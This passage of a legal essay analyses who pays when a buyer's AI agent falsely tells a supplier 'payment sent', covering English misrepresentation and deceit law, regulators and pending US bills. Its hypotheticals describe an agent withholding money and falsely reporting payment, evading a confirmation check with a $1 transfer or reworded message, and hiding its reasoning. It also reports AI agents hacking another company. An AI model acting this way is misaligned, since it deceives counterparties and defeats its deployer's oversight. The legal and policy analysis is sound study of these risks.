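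Section 2(1) of the 1967 Act is more favorable to the supplier. It applies when one party enters a contract after a misrepresentation by the other and suffers loss as a result. The speaker is liable unless it *proves* that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement, and did believe it, up to the time of the contract. Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, considered a similar dispute in *RBC Properties Pte Ltd v Defu Furniture Pte Ltd* (2014), over whether a company had reasonable grounds to believe that premises had the approvals needed for a furniture showroom.

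Moving the burden of proof to the buyer makes a big difference when an AI agent wrote the message. In a fraud claim, the supplier loses if nobody at the buyer knew about the missing payment. Under section 2(1), the buyer may lose for the same reason, because it is hard to prove that it believed the money had gone out if nobody looked at the payment or the email. Even if a court accepts that the buyer believed its own records, the buyer must still show that it was reasonable to trust its agent. The law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* predicts that questions of evidence will be central to AI disputes and suggests record-keeping as a safeguard. A missing session log would usually hurt the supplier in a fraud claim, but under section 2(1) it would hurt the buyer.

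The buyer's best defense under section 2(1) is that the bank wrongly confirmed the payment, since a bank's confirmation is a good reason to believe that a payment went through. The defense would fail if someone at the buyer learned the truth before the supplier accepted the order, because the buyer must hold that belief until then.

### Deceit and the wider measure of loss

To win damages for deceit in England, the supplier must prove that:

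- the buyer made a false statement of fact;
- it did so fraudulently, under the test in *Derry v Peek*;
- it intended the supplier to act on the statement;
- the supplier did act on it and suffered a loss.

The intention required by the third element is closer to D2 than to D1. The instructed statement meets all four elements if the manager knew nobody had paid. In the other cases, the supplier still has to find someone at the buyer who was dishonest.

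A written message makes the first element easy to prove. In *Smith New Court*, the claim failed on one of three statements, made in an early telephone call, because the parties could have misunderstood each other. A written message such as "We paid your $40,000 invoice today" is much less open to misunderstanding.

Deceit covers all the loss that flows directly from the fraud, including loss that nobody could have foreseen. In *Doyle v Olby*, Herbert Doyle bought an ironmonger's shop after the sellers told him that all its trade was over the counter. In fact, half the business came through a traveling salesman. Doyle discovered the fraud soon after the purchase but had put all his money into the shop and couldn't sell it for three years. The trial judge awarded him £1,500, based on the cost of making the sellers' statement true. The Court of Appeal instead compared his position before and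 after the fraud:

| Doyle's loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price of the business and its stock | £9,500 |
| Less the resale and other benefits | −£7,000 |
| Debts from running the shop | £3,000 |
| Damages | £5,500 |

The House of Lords approved this approach in *Smith New Court*. A Citibank employee invented rival bidders to persuade an investment firm, Smith, to buy about 28 million shares in the company Ferranti for £23.1 million. No one involved knew that someone else had already defrauded Ferranti on a huge scale. When the news came out, the shares collapsed, and Smith eventually sold them for £11.8 million.

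The Court of Appeal had awarded only £1.2 million, the difference between what Smith paid and what the shares would otherwise have sold for that day. The House of Lords restored an award of £10.8 million. Citibank's employee had nothing to do with the fraud on Ferranti, but he had induced Smith to buy shares that were already certain to fall, and Smith had bought them to hold.

The loan fee fits this rule well. The supplier arranged the loan because it believed the email, so the buyer can't avoid liability by saying it didn't know about the loan. The loss need not come from a contract with the buyer. In *Smith New Court*, Lord Steyn described the measure as the financial loss that flows directly from the victim's change of position. A change of position can be the overdraft, the loan or a decision to ship an order that the supplier had already accepted.

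The $40,000 is different because the email didn't create the debt. The debt would count as a loss from deceit only if the supplier could have collected the money by knowing the truth, for instance by demanding payment a week before the buyer became insolvent.

Deceit damages put the supplier where it would have been without the false statement, so they exclude the profit it expected from the $25,000 order. If the goods cost $18,000 to make, its loss is $18,000 less anything the buyer pays. It might recover up to $25,000 if it could have sold the same goods to another customer at that price. Claiming the contract price is simpler and usually better if the buyer is solvent, but the supplier can't collect both.

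Even a fraudster isn't liable for every loss that follows. Lord Steyn used an old example of a man who buys a slow horse because the seller lied about its racing record. If the horse already had a hidden disease and dies of it, the man can recover the whole price. If it catches the disease later, he can recover only the difference between the price and what the horse was worth when he bought it. By the same reasoning, the supplier has a strong claim for the goods if the buyer was already bound to fail when the supplier shipped them, and a weaker one if the buyer could have paid but was later ruined by a fire.

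The supplier must also limit its losses once it learns the truth. If it could then have canceled the loan for $4,000 but did nothing, it would have to bear the remaining $6,000 of the fee itself.

### Fraud damages without proof of fraud

In England, a supplier can sometimes recover the same damages as for fraud without proving fraud. The authority is *Royscot Trust Ltd v Rogerson* (1991), in which a car dealer filled in a customer's finance application. The car cost £7,600 and the customer had paid a £1,200 deposit, or about 16%. The dealer wrote £8,000 and £1,600, which made the deposit 20%, the finance company's minimum. The customer later sold the car, which he didn't yet own, and stopped paying. The finance company lost £3,625.24 and sued the dealer under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967 without alleging fraud.

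Under section 2(1), a speaker who would have been liable if the statement had been fraudulent "shall be so liable" even if it wasn't. The Court of Appeal read these words literally, so the dealer had to pay for all the losses that resulted from the finance agreements, including unforeseeable ones. This wider measure of damages may not have changed the result, because the court also found that a dealer should have foreseen that the customer might sell the car.

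*Royscot* has attracted heavy criticism. Richard Hooley argued that the section makes a careless speaker liable but doesn't settle how much the speaker owes, and that fraud deserves harsher treatment because it is morally worse. Guenter Treitel at first expected courts to use the fraud measure but later preferred the foreseeability test. In *Smith New Court*, Lord Steyn called the section's wording "rather loose", and neither he nor Lord Browne-Wilkinson would say whether *Royscot* was right. Liau, in *Abolishing the Fiction of Fraud in the Misrepresentation Act*, blames the section's clumsy wording for a "confusing conceptual tangle".

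The best argument for the decision is that the court's reading seems to fit the Act's wording. The history is less clear, because Parliament passed the Act two years before *Doyle v Olby* settled that fraud damages include unforeseeable losses, so it may not have considered how much it was increasing liability for carelessness. Still, Parliament did choose to tie the new liability to fraud, even if critics can say it never chose this result. Poole, Devenney and Shaw-Mellors call the interpretation controversial in *Chapter 9 key facts checklists* but still give it as the rule.

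Even this generous rule may not cover the supplier's loan fee, because *Royscot* awarded the losses that resulted from *entering the agreements*. The supplier borrowed because it expected the $40,000, a reason not necessarily connected with the new order. If it borrowed to buy materials for that order, the fee would result from the new contract, and section 2(1) could cover all $10,000 without proof of fraud. Otherwise the supplier would have to argue that the section covers every loss from the misrepresentation. The $900 raises the same problem, although contract law or negligence law will often cover it.

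### Other consequences of proving fraud

Fraud also affects whether the supplier's own carelessness counts against it. According to Freshfields, damages for harm from AI may be lower if the claimant contributed to the loss, particularly in a commercial setting. Suppose a court finds the supplier one-quarter responsible for its overdraft because it didn't check its bank account. The $900 would fall to $675 in negligence but stay the same in deceit, because contributory negligence is no defense to deceit in English law. A judge in *Doyle v Olby* suggested that a deceit victim who abandons ordinary prudence may lose part of the claim, but trusting a customer's plain statement for a few days doesn't seem reckless.

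Proof of fraud also strengthens the supplier's right to rescind. A court can award damages instead of rescission only if the misrepresentation wasn't fraudulent, so a supplier that proves fraud can't be limited to damages. This matters most if the buyer is insolvent. The time limit is also stricter without fraud. In *Leaf v International Galleries*, a gallery innocently misattributed a painting to Constable, and the buyer lost the right to rescind after five years. For fraud, time normally starts to run only when the victim should have discovered the truth, although a supplier will rarely need the extra time if it checks its bank account.

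Section 2(1) applies only between the parties to a contract, so the supplier can't use it against the manager who gave the instruction. The supplier can sue the manager for deceit, though. The couple in *Armstrong v Strain* tried to do this with the estate agent as well as the seller. If the buyer is insolvent and pays $2,500 toward the new order, the supplier's claim against the manager could include the other $15,500 of the goods' cost, the $900 and the $10,000, a total of $26,400 that it might otherwise never recover.

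A buyer may try to avoid liability with a contract term such as "we accept no responsibility for automated messages". Under section 3 of the 1967 Act, a term that excludes liability for a misrepresentation made before the contract has no effect unless the buyer shows that it is reasonable. The test doesn't depend on fraud, but it is hard to imagine a reasonable term that protects a buyer from liability for its own manager's deliberate lie.

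### Regulators and misleading messages

Regulators can act against misleading business practices without proving intent. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices or conduct. The FTC (2016) repeated this standard in a later policy statement.

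This standard is broader than the behavioral definitions in one respect, because it doesn't require anyone to form a false belief. A message that is likely to mislead can violate it even if every reader checks the message. The standard also doesn't require a pattern of errors or any gain. Intent can still serve as evidence, because the FTC presumes that a claim was material if the seller knew or should have known it was false. The FTC also presumes that any express claim, such as "payment sent", is material.

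If the buyer's agent had written "refund sent" to a consumer instead of "payment sent" to a supplier, all five versions of the message would probably be deceptive under the FTC's test, including the one based on the bank's mistake. A general disclaimer might not help, since the FTC warns that such disclaimers often fail to correct a misleading message. But the test is about consumers' decisions, so it is a poor fit for a business that supplies goods on credit. It also guides the FTC's own enforcement and doesn't give the supplier a claim for its $900.

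The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on March 9, 2026. The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for what an agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. It recommends testing agents before use, having people check their decisions, and fixing problems quickly. For an agent that handles refunds, for example, it recommends regular reviews by someone with suitable experience. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the consumers affected. Like the FTC's test, the guidance protects consumers rather than business suppliers.

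### Each claim and the losses it covers

The private claims in the table arise under English law. The supplier can combine some of them but can't recover the same loss twice.

| Claim | State of mind | Cases where it is likely to succeed | $40,000 invoice | $25,000 order | $900 interest | $10,000 loan fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | None | All five | Yes | Yes, the full price | No | No |
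| Breach of contract | None | All five, if payment was due | Through the debt claim | Through the debt claim | Probably | Only if both sides could have expected it |
| Rescission | None | All five, if the email induced the order | No | The goods instead of the price | No | No |
| Negligent misstatement | Carelessness | Failed call, no call and withheld payment, if the buyer had a duty and lacked proper checks | No | Loss within the scope of the duty | Probably | Only if foreseeable |
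| Section 2(1) | The buyer must prove a reasonable belief | All except probably the wrong confirmation, if the email induced the order | No | Loss from making the contract | Only if tied to the new order | Only if tied to the new order, but even if unforeseeable |
| Deceit | Knowledge, lack of belief or recklessness, and an intention that the supplier rely on the email | Instructed statement; others only if a person at the buyer was dishonest | Only if the email prevented collection | The supplier's loss on the goods | Yes | Yes, if it flows directly from the fraud |
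| FTC or CMA enforcement | No intent required | Similar messages to consumers | No | No | No | No |

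## Whether the classification should affect the remedy

A supplier in England can recover most of its loss without proving fraud, but it needs that proof to recover its $10,000 loan fee and to sue the dishonest manager personally. Whether deception should make even this much difference depends on whether the remedy is meant to compensate the supplier, punish a wrongdoer or repair the agent. The agent's beliefs matter more to some of these aims than to others.

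### The argument from equal losses

The case for ignoring the agent's beliefs has three premises:

1. The purpose of compensation is to repair a loss.
2. The supplier's loss is the same in all five cases.
3. The agent neither pays the compensation nor suffers when someone else pays it.
4. Therefore, compensation shouldn't depend on what the agent believed.

The first premise is true but incomplete. Compensation also takes money from someone, and there has to be a reason for that person to pay. If a flood had ruined the supplier's goods, the loss would be just as real, but the buyer wouldn't owe the supplier anything. Equal losses therefore don't guarantee equal claims against the buyer.

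The second premise holds because the five cases share one email and one supplier. In practice, deliberate lies may cause larger losses on average, since a liar can maintain the false story when the supplier asks questions. But a court can account for this by measuring the actual loss.

The third premise is true of current agents, which own nothing, but it doesn't by itself make an agent's beliefs irrelevant to the remedy. A dishonest bookkeeper often doesn't pay either, because the supplier sues the employer. The bookkeeper's beliefs still matter because the employer is liable for a wrong the bookkeeper committed. If an AI agent can't commit a wrong, the buyer's liability has to rest on something the buyer did, such as letting the agent write to creditors without checking its messages, and the agent's beliefs don't affect whether the buyer did that.

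The argument works once we add that premise, but it covers only the agent's beliefs. In the case of the instructed statement, the manager's beliefs could still matter.

### Liability for honest mistakes

Under the strongest version of this argument, the buyer could be liable even when its bank wrongly confirmed the transfer. Critics can object that liability for every honest error is too broad and discourages useful statements. A buyer that risks a lawsuit over each payment notice may stop sending them, and the supplier would then have to wait for its own bank to confirm payment.

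In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the speaker understood the message would put others in fear, because people might otherwise withhold lawful speech to avoid prosecution. Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that this reasoning doesn't apply to AI programs, which have no liberty to protect and don't hold back out of fear. They are right about the program, but the buyer decides whether it sends notices, and liability can discourage the buyer from letting it do so.

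A better reply is that the buyer can check its own payment records cheaply. The hypothetical agent described earlier sent 942 "payment sent" emails in a year, 45 of them false. Suppose an automatic check costs $1 per email and would catch all 45, and each false email costs a supplier $900. The buyer would spend $942 to prevent $40,500 of losses, and the check would be worthwhile at up to about $43 per email. Suppliers can't detect a false report as early, because a missing payment may just be a slow transfer.

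The buyer can also reduce its risk by wording its notices more accurately. "We requested the transfer today" is nearly as useful as "payment sent" and remains true if the transfer fails, so liability might make payment notices more precise without making them rarer. This reply wouldn't work for a newspaper or a doctor, because they often can't check their claims against their own records.

The number of possible claimants is a more reasonable concern, since a supplier might forward the email to a bank that then lends the supplier money. A rule could therefore protect only the recipient the deployer addressed.

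The reply is weakest in the case of the wrong confirmation, because the check might repeat the bank's mistake. Liability would then do little to prevent the loss and would mainly decide who bears it. There is still some reason to make the buyer bear it, since the buyer picked the bank and may have a claim against it. But if the bank's terms exclude such claims, one innocent business would be paying another.

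### Blame and deterrence

Intent matters much more for punishment. People generally think a liar deserves worse treatment than someone who made a mistake, even when the damage is the same. Ayres and Balkin explain that under United States copyright law, a copyright owner doesn't have to prove intent to win, but "willful" infringement can raise statutory damages to as much as $150,000 per work.

Deciding who deserves punishment is harder when the deceiver is an AI agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like a criminal indictment with a confession (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The withheld payment is similar, but neither case has an employee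 to punish, and no human at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone.

The lawyer Elimu Kajunju suggested to Johnson that companies can no longer claim ignorance once such incidents have happened several times. This bases blame on what the company knew. Fining it for its agent's "intent" would be worse, because it would punish people who may have done everything they reasonably could.

Deterrence gives another reason to treat deliberate lies differently. Suppose a buyer's manager sends false payment notices to gain time, and each one is worth $500 to the buyer and costs the supplier $900. If every supplier claimed its $900, lying would lose money. If only one in four claims, the average cost to the buyer is $225 per notice and lying is profitable. A court would have to award more than $2,000 per successful claim to make lying unprofitable.

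Deterring carelessness rarely requires such a large penalty. With the same one-in-four chance of a claim, skipping the $1 check saves the hypothetical buyer about $21 for each false report but costs it an average of $225 in compensation, so ordinary compensation is enough to make the check worthwhile.

In this example, the manager is the person to deter. Damages don't deter an agent directly, although they may lead its developer to train it differently. Higher damages for *recorded* plans to deceive could backfire, because a developer could avoid them by training the agent to stop writing down its reasons instead of training it to stop withholding payments.

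### Dividing the loss with the developer

Once the buyer has compensated the supplier, it may want to recover some of the money from the company that developed the agent. The reason for the false message matters to that claim. The developer has no reason to pay if the manager told the agent to make the false statement, or if the agent accurately passed on a bank's mistake. It bears more responsibility if its model regularly reports success after an error, or decides to keep money it was supposed to send. If the agent never made the payment request, both companies could have prevented the false message, the developer through training and the buyer through a check.

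These distinctions depend on who controlled the cause, and they don't correspond exactly to whether the report was deceptive. Whether the failed call satisfies D1 depends on whether the agent believed the error message, but the developer's share of the blame could be the same either way.

In practice, contracts often settle the remedy before anyone looks at why a report was false. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains that UK law implies a duty of reasonable care and skill into contracts for AI agents, but that this duty doesn't guarantee accurate output. AI suppliers usually won't add such a guarantee, and their contracts typically put the risk of wrong output on the customer.

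Some providers have gone further. The National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* reports that Meta's terms, set to take effect on October 30, 2026, make business customers entirely responsible for AI errors. The terms cover any business use of Meta's products, from advertising to WhatsApp Business accounts. Continued use counts as acceptance, and customers can opt out only of the arbitration clause. OpenAI revised its ChatGPT Business Hub terms in November 2026 after lawyers criticized them, but Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that businesses still give up certain claims arising from their "Business Agent", essentially a chatbot for that business.

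The supplier hasn't agreed to any of these terms, so they shouldn't reduce what it can claim from the buyer. They determine whether the buyer can recover that cost from the developer, and may leave the buyer with no claim even when the facts strongly support one.

The providers' position has some merit when a company builds its own payment agent on a general-purpose model, because the company chooses the instructions, tools and checks, and the model's developer can't see any of them. But Mondaq's *Contracting For Agentic AI Solutions* also describes ready-made agents for jobs such as answering suppliers' payment inquiries, where the customer has little or no control over how the agent works. It proposes contracts modeled on outsourcing, in which the provider is responsible for a service and the contract specifies what the agent may do and when a person must approve its actions. For a ready-made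 payment agent, that seems fairer than making the customer responsible for everything.

### Repairing the agent

Compensation doesn't fix the agent. The supplier could receive the same sum in every case while the buyer needed a different repair each time:

| Case | Likely repair | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed call | Block the email after an error, and keep errors in any summary of the session | Buyer |
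| No call | Allow no confirmation without a payment record | Buyer |
| Withheld payment | Take payments away from the agent, then retrain or withdraw it | Buyer for withdrawal, usually the developer for retraining |
| Wrong confirmation | Correct the bank's system or check a second source | Bank or buyer |
| Instructed statement | Discipline the manager and restrict who can dictate payment notices | Buyer |
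| Repeated report | Save the payment tool's reply with every note in the agent's memory | Buyer, or the developer of the memory software |

To catch the no-call case, the buyer's software looks for a completed transfer with the right amount, account and invoice number before an email containing "payment sent" goes out. If it finds none, it holds the email. A confabulating agent will sometimes trigger the block, but it has no motive to get around the check.

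An agent that wants to keep the money might get around the block by sending $1 to create a payment record, or by telling the supplier that "the funds are on their way", which the software may not recognize as a confirmation. Even if the block works perfectly, the supplier remains unpaid, because blocking the message doesn't make the agent send the money.

Choosing the right remedy is the best practical reason to care about intent. Unlike an agent that fills gaps with likely sentences, an agent that makes false reports because people believe them will probably look for other ways to mislead when one stops working. A buyer that confuses the two could scrap a useful agent that needed one extra check, or leave its bank account open to an agent that shouldn't have access.

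The buyer doesn't have to meet a court's standard of proof to suspend an agent. It could do so after reading one plan to withhold a payment, even if the reasoning later turned out to be unreliable, because a wrong suspension causes only some inconvenience. A wrong finding of fraud can cost a great deal of money and damage a reputation.

### What the supplier would have to prove

A rule that looks fair can still fail the supplier if it has no access to the evidence. The three possible rules in the table demand very different things:

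| Basis for compensation | What the supplier must show | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's intent | The agent didn't believe the email and meant the supplier to believe it | Recorded reasoning, if the buyer kept it, and data from inside the model, which the developer may control |
| A systematic effect | The agent tends to report failed payments as sent | The buyer's records of many payments, or repeated runs of the same agent |
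| A false statement about the buyer's own payment | The email was false and caused the loss | Mostly the supplier's own email, bank statement and accounts |

The intent rule is the hardest to use. Even researchers with full access to a model can't yet reliably show what it believed when it wrote a particular sentence, and a supplier trying to recover $900 can't afford to try.

Showing a systematic effect may take as few as ten runs. Suppose the question is whether the agent misreports 45% of failed payments or only 5%. An expert could repeat the failed transfer ten times and call the agent biased if it falsely reports success at least twice. This test would identify the 45% agent about 98% of the time and wrongly call the 5% agent biased about 9% of the time. The main difficulty is getting access to the same model, instructions and tools, because the buyer may have changed the instructions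 since the false report and the developer may have replaced the model.

Even a perfect result wouldn't quite settle the supplier's claim, because it would show what the agent tends to do, and the supplier wants compensation for the loss caused by one email. A rare mistake by a reliable agent could cause the same loss.

### Deployers who keep no records

An intent test can reward deployers for keeping poor records. Suppose compensation rose from $900 to $10,900 whenever the agent's reasoning showed a plan to deceive. A buyer that deleted the reasoning could make a withheld payment look like a missing tool call and save $10,000. The buyer would do best to keep the bank's replies, which can prove an honest mistake, and delete only the reasoning, which is more likely to count against it.

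Buyers also have a reason to keep full logs, since their engineers need them to find faults. Outside pressure may give them another. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reads recent guidance from US cybersecurity and national security agencies as a sign that companies will have to monitor their agents and explain what the agents do. But a company could do both and still delete the agents' reasoning after a week.

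A court could order the buyer to disclose the payment request, the tool's reply and the text that was in the agent's context when it wrote the email. The order can be limited to these records, which matters because a full session log may contain other suppliers' details. It would not help if the records were never made.

Legislators could require companies to preserve records. The office of Democratic Rep. Ted Lieu describes a proposed "kill switch" bill that would require companies to report certain AI incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights. For an unpaid invoice, a simpler requirement to keep the session log for as long as the supplier could sue would be enough, although it would cost small businesses something and wouldn't help if their model wrote no reasoning.

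Another answer is to shift the burden of proof to the buyer, but the result depends on what the buyer has to prove. If it must prove that its agent didn't intend to deceive, even an honest buyer with complete logs will struggle, because the absence of a written plan is weak evidence of honesty. Every confabulation could then be treated as fraud. If the buyer must instead prove that it checked the payment before the email went out, a careful buyer can do so with one line from its records, and a buyer without records loses. Section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act already works much like this when a false statement leads to a contract. The log problem is therefore a reason to make the buyer prove it took care, and to keep ordinary compensation independent of the agent's intent.

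### Proposals between the two positions

Ayres and Balkin treat AI programs as "risky agents" that have no intentions and act on behalf of people. They think that requiring proof of intent could make the use of AI programs immune from liability, and propose two alternatives. A court can ascribe an intention to a program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. A court can also apply an objective standard by asking whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the standard for AI would be reasonableness. Where a stricter rule already applies, such as strict liability, it would stay.

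For the supplier, this would avoid most arguments about the agent's mind. The results would probably be much the same as in an English negligence claim.

The two methods can give different answers when an agent withholds a payment despite the buyer's careful testing and monitoring. Under the objective standard, the buyer wouldn't be liable because it took reasonable care. Yet Ayres and Balkin also say that replacing a human agent with an AI one generally shouldn't lower a person's duty of care. Even a careful employer would be liable if a human bookkeeper had done the same. Ascribing an intention to the program might partly close this gap. The presumption covers the agent's intention that the supplier rely on the email, but fraud also requires scienter.

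In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) instead propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate an agent's status as a legal person from the attribution of its conduct, so a court could attribute the conduct to a person or company without treating the agent as a legal person. The withheld payment could then count as the buyer's fraud, as it would if a bookkeeper had planned it. But the supplier would again need evidence about the agent, and the buyer would again have a reason not to keep that evidence.

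Strict liability for statements about the deployer's own transactions is simpler. If a business told a supplier that it had paid, shipped or refunded something, and the statement was false, the business would have to cover the supplier's losses from relying on it. This liability would resemble the guarantee that Carson sees in such statements. The rule should also apply to emails typed by people, since otherwise a company could reduce its liability just by having an employee press "send". The main drawback is that a blameless buyer would have to pay for its bank's error.

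A compromise would let the buyer avoid liability if it proves that it took reasonable steps. Ayres and Balkin point to a similar bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. The bill would have replaced the scienter requirement for securities violations involving AI with strict liability, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. A similar rule for payment notices would leave the supplier with its loss after a wrong confirmation but protect it in most other cases.

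Finally, intent could matter only for punishment. The supplier would receive the same compensation in all five cases, and a court would consider the manager's intent only when deciding on a fine, a criminal penalty or extra damages. This option fits the argument from equal losses best, but it leaves open whether the supplier can recover the $10,000 loan fee. English law currently allows recovery of unforeseeable losses mostly in cases of fraud. A uniform rule would either deny the fee to victims of deliberate lies or make honest buyers pay for a loan they had never heard of. Limiting everyone to foreseeable losses, with a separate penalty for liars, would treat honest buyers better but victims of fraud worse, unless the victims received the penalty. This disadvantage to victims is a fair reason for the existing rule to let a *person's* dishonesty widen the recoverable loss.

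### The AI Agent Accountability Act and related bills

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1, 2026, would not help the supplier. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill deals with hacking offenses under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against breaking into computers. A false email about an invoice isn't hacking, but the bill might apply if the agent broke into the bank's system to create a fake payment record.

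Its standards for companies are still interesting as a model. Developers would be liable, in civil and criminal cases, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. This is close to Ayres and Balkin's objective standard, although they don't propose imprisoning anyone for falling short of it. Operators, the companies that run agents, would be liable if they "knowingly" ran an agent that "recklessly" caused damage, in MeriTalk's summary. That wording seems to make liability depend on whether a program was reckless, which would bring back the dispute about the agent's mind. Hawley's own explanation avoids this problem, because he wants companies to be liable when they design agents recklessly and users when they deploy them recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

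The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to stop companies from committing hacking offenses. A similar power over false payment notices would help fix the cause as well as address the loss, since a court could order a company to stop sending confirmations it has not checked.

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (November 9, 2026) still described the bill as not having passed. The law firm sees businesses caught between lawmakers who want to hold them liable and AI providers whose contracts make customers "solely responsible" for mistakes.

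The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, would deal with that conflict more directly by treating AI systems as products and making developers liable for defective designs. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that a claimant could use circumstantial evidence to show a defect, and that contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability would be unenforceable. But a company that deployed an AI system would be liable mainly if it had substantially modified or intentionally misused the system. A supplier might therefore have to sue a developer it had never dealt with under this bill, rather than the buyer that sent the email.

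A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 expressly includes financial harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). If the developer and the deployer both contributed to the harm, the supplier could recover the full amount from either and leave them to divide it. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. In mid-October 2026, The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections.
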